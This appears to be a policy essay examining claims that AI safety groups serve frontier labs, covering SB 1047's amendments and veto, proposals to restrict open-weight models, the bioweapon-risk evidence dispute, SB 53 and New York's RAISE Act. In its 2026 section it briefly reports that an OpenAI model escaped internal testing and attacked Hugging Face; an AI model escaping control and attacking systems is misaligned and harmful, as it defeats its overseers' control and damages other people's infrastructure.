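| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Done |
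| Remove a section on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Done |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if higher | Partly done, with a flat $10 million |
| Let the state only raise the computing threshold | Not done; the state could "update" it |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Not done |
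| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not done; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

The limit on enforcement mattered most. Under the earlier version, the attorney general could seek penalties from a developer that neglected its safety duties even if no harm had occurred. Brookings says the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher quoted by Obsolete, thought the change would matter less in practice because companies' lawyers would scare them into complying. He was more disturbed by Anthropic's statement in its letter that sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril".

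This is the best evidence for the agency claim. According to Obsolete, the bill's supporters feared a veto and weakened the bill hoping to soften the industry's opposition, and the company that gained most was one whose safety culture they admired. But sponsors of almost any contested bill bargain with its opponents. These sponsors refused several of Anthropic's demands, including the one on whistleblowers, a subject Google, Meta and Microsoft barely mentioned in their letters. They also kept campaigning for the bill although three of the largest AI developers wanted it defeated.

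Two of Anthropic's requests had opposite implications for competition. One was to remove the section requiring uniform prices, which would have made it harder for sellers of computing and AI models to give favoured customers better terms. Its removal may have left smaller firms with less protection. Anthropic said the section had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. The other was to let a state agency raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The agency could then only have released companies from the law, which a firm trying to burden its smaller rivals would not have requested.

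### Whether the bill would have ended open-source AI

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers to oppose the bill, argued that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI. Requiring developers to be able to switch off every downloaded copy of a model would amount to banning the release of its weights.

In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or covered model derivative "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies. The original developer had no duty to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running, because the developer no longer controlled it.

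Li had some excuse for her reading of the bill. Brookings traces the wording through its versions and finds that an amendment of 20 June had already limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control, but had left the phrase "a covered model" without any such limit. A reader could reasonably have taken that phrase to include a model already released. The August amendments closed the gap, and after that the claim was wrong.

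Andreessen Horowitz made a different claim, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The claim relied on the bill's definition of a derivative, which set no minimum cost at the time. But the safety duties applied only to "developers", meaning those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A start-up that adapted Meta's Llama for a few thousand dollars would not have had to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor.

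Meta would have remained at least partly responsible for versions of its model that others had modified, and this was the main problem for open-weight developers. They would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and their safety protocol would have had to cover later modifications by others. (Read literally, the bill's clumsy definition of a fine-tuned derivative excludes copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which can hardly have been the intention.) Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future open-weight model could help someone build a weapon, a jury might well decide that releasing it was careless.

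Existing negligence law might lead a jury to the same conclusion, so it is hard to say how much SB 1047 would have added. Mozilla (2024) argued in a letter that responsibility should be "tailored and proportionate". This objection was more careful than Li's, and more of it still applied after the amendments. The bill would have allowed open release but made it legally riskier than selling access to a closed model, and that risk would have grown as models became more dangerous. Small companies that relied on free models needed to know whether Meta would keep publishing its largest ones under those conditions. Meta suggested it might not, but it had a strong incentive to say so while the bill was pending.

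### Hendrycks, Gray Swan and undisclosed interests

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Gorrell connected the two roles in an article that Pirate Wires (2024) published in July, days after Gray Swan's public launch. The Center had helped draft a bill that made safety audits compulsory, and Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the data those audits would need.

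Gray Swan replied that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Fortune (2024) reported that he announced the same decision on X. Astral Codex Ten values the equity he gave away at about $20 million.

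The charge was fair. Even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, auditors and labs might have bought its tools, and a testing requirement benefits companies that sell tests. Hendrycks should have sold his stake before his organisation sponsored the bill. His divestment removed the conflict for the rest of the campaign, at considerable cost to himself. However, the conflict had little to do with serving frontier labs, because compulsory audits would have moved money from the labs to testing companies. If anyone supported the bill for profit, it was the compliance industry.

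Hendrycks's role as a safety adviser to xAI, the one frontier developer that clearly backed the bill, comes closer to fitting the agency claim. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year. Astral Codex Ten guesses that he persuaded Musk to support SB 1047. If so, the safety group influenced the lab rather than the reverse. Nothing in the final text favoured xAI, which would have had to follow the same rules as OpenAI once it trained a model above the threshold.

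Opponents of the bill also had financial interests, and did not always disclose them. Astral Codex Ten points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz and did not disclose this in her Fortune article against the bill. Members of Congress then cited the article in their letter against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi praised Li as California's top AI academic. According to Obsolete, Representative Zoe Lofgren, who led the congressional opposition, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

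*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, similarly reports that some academics who called for "evidence-based" AI policy had not disclosed their ties to the AI industry. It also notes that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Li's undisclosed investment doesn't make her reading of the shutdown clause wrong, just as Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan doesn't make audits a bad idea. But critics who think his stake discredited SB 1047 should apply the same standard to Li's stake and the case against the bill.

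### Whether liability gives incumbents an advantage

Besides pointing to the labs' opposition, supporters answered the charge of regulatory capture by distinguishing liability from licensing. Obsolete concedes that a licensing regime would "maybe advantage established players", but holds that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) also stressed that the bill had no licensing regime. Newcomers would not have needed permission to enter the market under SB 1047, unlike under the airline rules Stigler described.

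Several details of the bill support this argument. The penalties were a percentage of a model's computing cost, so they grew with the size of the project. Damages cost a rich company more than a poor one, because a start-up can lose no more than it owns, while Google could pay a $500 million judgment in full. The bill also voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Without that clause, OpenAI could have required every start-up that built on its models to cover OpenAI's losses.

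Companies disliked the prospect of liability. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech", and GovTech reported that companies, Meta most clearly, objected to being held responsible for what others did with their technology.

Anthropic did propose more liability, however, so Obsolete is wrong that no firm wanted it. In its July letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to drop most of the rules that applied before a disaster and instead hold a developer partly liable if a poor safety protocol contributed to one. Anthropic had already adopted a safety protocol, called having one a "reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model, and complained in August that some of its competitors still had none. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues something similar, that a large company may want the law to require what it already does.

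The final text would have helped such a company somewhat. A court judging reasonable care would have considered whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models, so the labs that wrote the first protocols would have set much of the standard for later developers. This would have put pressure on large developers that had done less and on any newcomer with $100 million to spend on a model, but not on the thousands of companies below the threshold. A safety law is meant mainly to make careless competitors catch up, so this advantage is weak evidence of capture.

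Open-weight developers are the exception, because they would have faced the same standard of care as companies with closed models without having those companies' means of stopping misuse after release. Liability would therefore have given OpenAI some advantage over Meta, but none over a small company with a closed model. OpenAI still opposed the bill, presumably because it worried more about its own liability than about competition from Meta's Llama models.

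Astral Codex Ten claims that the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta proved the theory of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". Their opposition did refute the idea that the Center for AI Safety was acting for those three companies. But the $100 million threshold is a better answer to the claim that the bill would have helped large companies at the expense of small ones, because it would have spared small developers even if every lab had supported the bill.

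### The veto

The State Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already urged Newsom to veto it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but said "substantial problems" remained. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He agreed with Wiener that California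 could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might be justified.

Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out small developers, was the opposite of what most of its opponents had said. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had complained that it would burden small developers. Google had made Newsom's point to the EU. But a law based on that point would have to cover small developers, which would make the moat argument much stronger. Newsom proposed no such law. Wiener replied that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough.

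Astral Codex Ten blames the veto on Newsom's ties to technology investors, particularly Ron Conway, a major donor who helped him survive a 2021 recall vote and lobbied against the bill. This is plausible, but the evidence is his personal connections, and a governor of California has reason to worry about the AI industry even without pressure from a donor. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers on AI rules, with Li named first.

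His second reason, that the law should look at how people use AI, is close to what AI-ethics critics say. He also noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and listed deepfakes, privacy and disruption to jobs among the subjects legislators had addressed. In that session the bill on catastrophic risk failed while bills on present harms became law, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that attention to catastrophic risk would displace attention to present harms. The large labs had also fought the bills he signed much less than they fought SB 1047.

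The fight over SB 1047 seems to have changed how some on the left saw AI safety advocates. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had earlier described talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room", according to Obsolete. In a later account of how companies recast regulation as a barrier to innovation, the institute treated the campaign against SB 1047 as a sign that much of the industry would resist even a narrow safety bill. By that account, the bill's sponsors were among the industry's opponents.

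The legislature, which had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, did not try to override this one. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the next year. Legislators removed even its requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

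## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Some safety groups had asked for tighter limits on open-weight models than those in SB 1047. Open-source advocates object to any such limit with an argument that doesn't depend on compliance costs or on anyone's motives:

1. A closed lab earns money by selling access to a model that only it can run.
2. If another developer publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good, customers can run that one themselves. The closed lab has to cut its prices or lose them.
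3. A limit on releasing weights takes the free model off the market or keeps it well behind the best closed ones. A duty to monitor users or recall a faulty model does the same, because open developers can do neither.
4. The closed lab never meant to publish its weights, so the limit costs it nothing.
5. It therefore gains, even if the people who proposed the limit only wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

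*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, argues that a law regulating the release of model weights would not hurt OpenAI or Google ("quite the opposite, in fact"). OpenAI had released the weights of hardly any significant language models for years, and Google had released only small ones that did not compete with its products. The essay proposes regulating deployment, meaning the use of a model in a product or service, instead of release. That would protect open developers, but the law would take effect only once a criminal already had the model.

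The argument is sound for a law that only restricts release. Most actual proposals also put duties on closed models, so the advantage to closed labs would have come with obligations. Some developers who publish weights are large companies, which can use outsiders' improvements in their own products and hire people who already know their tools. Meta was the most prominent company doing this in 2023.

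### What the groups proposed

The Centre for the Governance of AI published the most cautious of the proposals in September 2023. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) said that openness had brought large net benefits so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". It recommended that, before releasing a model's weights, a developer should test what others could make the model do by retraining it. If the risks outweighed the benefits, the developer should choose an alternative, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. The paper also said that governments should enforce this through liability, fines or licences when the stakes were high enough.

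Seger and colleagues set no threshold and made clear in a footnote that they did not consider existing models too risky. They warned that companies "might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". None of them listed an AI company as an affiliation, whereas eight of the 24 authors on that July's licensing paper did.

Other groups did set thresholds. In a January 2024 essay carried by Ben's Bites (2024), the anonymous blogger 1a3orn named four groups whose demands would have affected models that anyone could already download. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, had suggested strict rules for any model that used about 10²³ operations in training, had 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The rules would have covered Meta's Llama 2, and 1a3orn thought they amounted to a ban on publishing it.

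The Future Society's three-tier plan for the EU required developers in the middle tier to be able to withdraw a model already in use. It was less strict than the Future of Life Institute's plan for small developers of closed models, but not for small developers of open ones. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, wanted to forbid the open release of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations or scoring above 85% on MMLU. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had called on the government to stop the release of Llama 2.

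The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (April 2024) was a complete draft law that covered permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. It would have required developers to run monthly tests on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A model that scored 80% on certain benchmarks would have been classed as "high-concern", and its developer would have needed separate permits for the hardware, training, weights and deployment.

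The draft told regulators to weigh the benefits of open source fairly and not to refuse anyone automatically. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, pointed out in a letter to *Reason* that open-source projects would pay no application fees. But that exemption is of little use to a project that cannot get a permit, and thezvi, a blogger who broadly supported the draft, concluded in *RTFB* that a high-concern model with open weights would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment. For example, its developer could not trace the copies, prevent dangerous modifications or shut the model down.

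A week after the draft came out, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a licensing framework for future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, listed the framework among moves to "ban or de facto ban" frontier open-source AI. That is too strong, because the framework expressly allows open release if the government permits it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups, welcomed the framework and, in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), asked for a wider scope.

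The table adds rough training costs, using the 2023 licensing paper's estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million.

| Proposal | Threshold in operations | Training cost at 2023 prices | Consequence for open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10²³ | $100,000 | A ban in effect, according to 1a3orn |
| The Future Society, 2023 | 10²³ | $100,000 | The developer must be able to recall the model |
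| Center for AI Policy, early position | 3 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | A ban |
| Center for AI Policy, draft law of 2024 | 10²⁴ | $1 million | Monthly tests, then permits for high-concern models |
| Four senators, 2024 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | A licence, available for low-risk models |

The Center for AI Safety's early suggestion of a rule starting at $100,000 would have covered university laboratories and small start-ups. It is therefore much better evidence for the claim that think tanks' proposals have the effect of helping frontier companies than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored and whose computing threshold was a thousand times higher.

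Nobody seems to have counted all the safety groups that wanted limits. 1a3orn listed seven, including SaferAI, PauseAI and StopAI, and acknowledged that other groups did not share their aims. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which supported limits conditionally, would be an eighth. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked for thorough testing of advanced open-weight systems and for legal duties on their developers, but not for a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) describes most safety organisations as "quietly neutral" and identifies none that makes the issue central to its activism. Groups that publicly sought limits were apparently a minority, though the others' silence doesn't mean they supported open release.

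### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2023, safety groups' main argument for restricting open models was that one might help someone make a biological weapon. That November, in *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every source on the subject that Seger and colleagues had cited. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model tells people something they could not easily find elsewhere, and that what stops them is a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill. 1a3orn found no good evidence of either in any of the sources.

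In the most cited experiment, three groups of students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant information, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so the experiment could not show how much the chatbots had added. In a later study, people with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, one modified to remove its safeguards. They obtained some of the information they would have needed, again with no comparison group. A co-author later accepted that the study did not show that existing open models raised the risk, but stood by the warning about future ones.

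The best evidence came from Anthropic. After biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was small but growing fast. Anthropic did not publish the data, so the case for restricting open models relied partly on trusting a company that sells a closed one.

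1a3orn also examined the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked, and half a million dollars to another organisation whose statement Seger and colleagues had cited. Open Philanthropy had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that either the funder sincerely wanted an answer and its grantees forgot the control group, or it wanted citations to support a ban it already favoured.

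The criticism of the experiments was right, and it mattered because policy papers were citing the experiments as though they had settled the question. But 1a3orn overstated the position of Seger and colleagues' report in describing it as an argument for banning powerful open models, since its recommendation depended on a risk assessment of each model. The funding doesn't show that anyone paid for a particular conclusion. The essay's source for the opposite view, that producing a weapon is far harder than learning how, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Still, a funder that cared about the answer should have insisted on a control group.

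### Marginal risk and the government's answer

Researchers with a more favourable view of open models turned this criticism into a general method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

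1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Examine the defences already in place.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the release of weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added. This lack of evidence counts against a ban at the time, but it doesn't show that the risk was low. The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each model is compared with the last, every release may add only a little risk even as the total grows large, and nobody can take back the earlier models. Even so, in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus"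 in favour of assessing openness by marginal risk.

The US government reached a similar position. Biden's executive order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, for advice on open weights. The agency received more than 330 comments, and Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among the commenters. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the agency to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

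On 30 July 2024 NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the open-weight models then available. It advised officials to collect and evaluate evidence of risks and act on it, and said the government could still restrict certain classes of model later. The agency conceded that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. Critics had accused safety groups of capturing AI policy under Biden, but his administration declined to impose the limits on open-weight models that some of those groups wanted.

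### Open models in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best open models were Chinese. Astral Codex Ten estimated that they were about six months behind the best closed models. Models had become very good at hacking, and in July an OpenAI model escaped from internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models on national security grounds, and more than a hundred companies signed a letter supporting open weights.

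Federal proposals from that month mostly put their duties on closed labs. thezvi described two of them in *AI #179 Part 2*, the first before reading the bill. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require licences only from companies with very large revenues and spending on AI. An early analysis of the bill concluded that it would not end open source, but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to cut off a model in a crisis. It covers only models that a company hosts, not those that people download and run themselves. As written, the bill burdens closed labs but not their open competitors, though open-source advocates may reasonably fear that Congress will later remove the exemption.

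The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 could favor closed models over open ones. Officials had sent a draft in July to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which keep their best models closed. Tests before release can cover open models too, but the effect on them depends on what counts as a pass. Leicht's *Locked Down* recounts that the administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after the company had explained its classifiers, separate systems that help the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without classifiers. If officials expect this safeguard from every developer, an open model cannot pass even if an equally capable closed model does.

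In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls the likely result a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He cites an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski accepts that the dangers of advanced AI are real and does not argue for unconditional openness. He wants a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a lab.

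Konwinski notes that training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and this would concentrate the industry even if no government restricted weights. But people without billions can still study and adapt published models, and a restriction would prevent that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise similar to the four senators', with tiers of release based on demonstrated safety.

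### Who gains, and who was asking

The claim that think tanks' proposals would in effect help frontier companies is stronger for open-weight restrictions than for licensing in general or SB 1047. The early proposals, with thresholds of 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations, would have removed free competitors to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and hurt academics and start-ups most. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have hurt Meta most. In both cases closed labs would have gained an advantage, although that might have been worth accepting if the open-weight models were dangerous enough.

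Restricting open-weight models would not have benefited large companies as a whole. Meta, which published its Llama models, opposed limits on open source for years, and in July 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still writing that openness makes people safer. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also signed the letter on open weights, sell the chips and cloud computing needed to run free models.

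The closed labs also did not publicly ask for what the strictest safety groups wanted. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted lighter rules for open-source developers, and OpenAI and Google both signed the 2026 letter. As thezvi remarks, they gave up nothing by signing, and they may have said something else in private. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had never advocated a ban. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and for release only after developers had reduced the risks. Since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, this rule might soon block the release of the best ones.

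There is little support for the claim that safety groups act as agents of the labs. The groups' early demands went beyond anything the labs had publicly requested, and PauseAI and StopAI also wanted to restrict the labs' own training. Closed labs had the most to gain from a campaign against open weights in 2026, when cheap Chinese models were competing with theirs, but most safety groups stayed out of the dispute. Astral Codex Ten gave partly tactical reasons for staying neutral. It expects governments to ban dangerous open models after the first serious attack, and would rather save its political capital for the risk of a takeover by a superintelligent system, which the closed labs are closest to building.

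## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator. Safety groups again co-sponsored the bill, and this time Anthropic endorsed it. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Supporters of SB 1047 had answered the charge of capture by pointing to the labs that opposed the bill. That answer is less convincing for SB 53, because Anthropic and the safety groups both supported it.

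### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

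The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places the main duties on large developers. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators, but the law sets no standard for any of these. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. For models it uses internally, it must send confidential summaries of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

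A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on such risks may report them to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report risks internally.

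Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### What the legislature dropped

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Who had objected in 2024 |
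|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No new liability | Meta; Anthropic wanted a different form of liability |
| Testing | Compulsory before release | The developer describes the tests it chooses | Meta, which said the tests did not exist |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Fei-Fei Li, rather than a lab |
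| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Anthropic had reservations |
| Injunctions before any harm | Available to the attorney general | Not in the act | Anthropic |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | None | Anthropic |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety incidents | Anthropic |

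Anthropic's name appears often partly because it sent California the most detailed list of objections. SB 53 also closely matches most of the replacement Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Companies design and publish their own safety protocols, and before a disaster the state acts mainly against those that fail to publish or follow one, or that lie about it. But SB 53 omits the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed, which could have cost the company far more than the rest of its proposal.

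The resemblance does not show that Anthropic dictated the bill. After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier AI. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its chief global affairs officer, which looks awkward. But the group had cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, while Anthropic wanted an exemption based on size.

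SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and took contractors out of the whistleblower section. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

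### Who wanted the bill and who wanted it changed

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Secure AI Project, a safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, registered their support. The state's union federation, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy, whose main concerns are workers, children and surveillance respectively, also registered support, which suggests they didn't think the bill was displacing their issues.

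Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, competition could tempt labs to cut back on safety work and disclosure. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules. In 2024 it had asked that the state be allowed to raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Now it worried that the threshold might miss some powerful models, and this concern is a step towards the wider coverage that critics fear.

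OpenAI, by contrast, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. A voluntary signature would then have satisfied a compulsory state law, which is close to what Yew and Judge call backburning. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. The final law includes only a narrow version of his first request, allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.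 That year, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode in a separate legal fight.

Neither Meta nor Google appears on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. AllMind, which publishes machine-written summaries, reports that Meta gave the bill qualified support as a "step in that direction". Much of the lobbying happened in private. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were complaining to Wiener's office about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

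Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) wrote a letter opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Their first complaint was that the bill left out small developers. They wrote that coverage should depend on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model.

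The trade groups had a point in objecting to the revenue threshold, and the governor's working group had made it too. But without the threshold, the law would have put the full duties on start-ups that train frontier models, so the trade groups were asking for something much closer to a barrier to new competitors than the bill the safety groups had sponsored. The trade groups may have been sincere, but they may also have known that a bill covering start-ups would have had many more opponents.

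### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. AI investors later funded election spending against Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, but only after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as signing "on the basis of this agreement". Legislators introduced the amending bill in January 2026, and it became law by the end of March.

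| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives safety reports | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

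Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the thresholds, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the new penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the new office. Most of New York's remaining duties, including the published framework, follow California's.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that technology companies pressed for changes before the agreement. The large labs benefited because the maximum penalties fell by 90%, but some of their challengers benefited too. A start-up that had spent $100 million on computing and earned almost nothing could have had the same duties as Google under the June text, but it has only the light ones under the amended law. If the industry had wanted to use the New York law to keep out competitors,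 it would have left the spending threshold alone and bargained over the penalties.

The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called transparency "the starting point, not the finish line", and that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the result measured support.

As of December 2026, nobody has had to comply with the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, unless a federal challenge blocks it first.

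### Existing practice made law, or the most that could pass

On one reading of these laws, safety groups spent two years turning what the labs already did into a legal duty. Anthropic made the same point in its endorsement, and California's legislature found in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Incumbents spend little to comply, face small fines and can tell the public that the state regulates them. Anthropic presumably didn't have to change much to comply. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would do so, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported.

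On the other reading, the groups had just lost a stronger bill to a veto and accepted what the same governor would sign. The summer draft of SB 53 is better evidence of what they wanted than their statements after the bill passed. That draft required audits, protected contractors and set penalties ten times higher than the final law's. Anthropic had objected to the audits and contractor protections in 2024, so a group acting on its behalf would be unlikely to have put them back.

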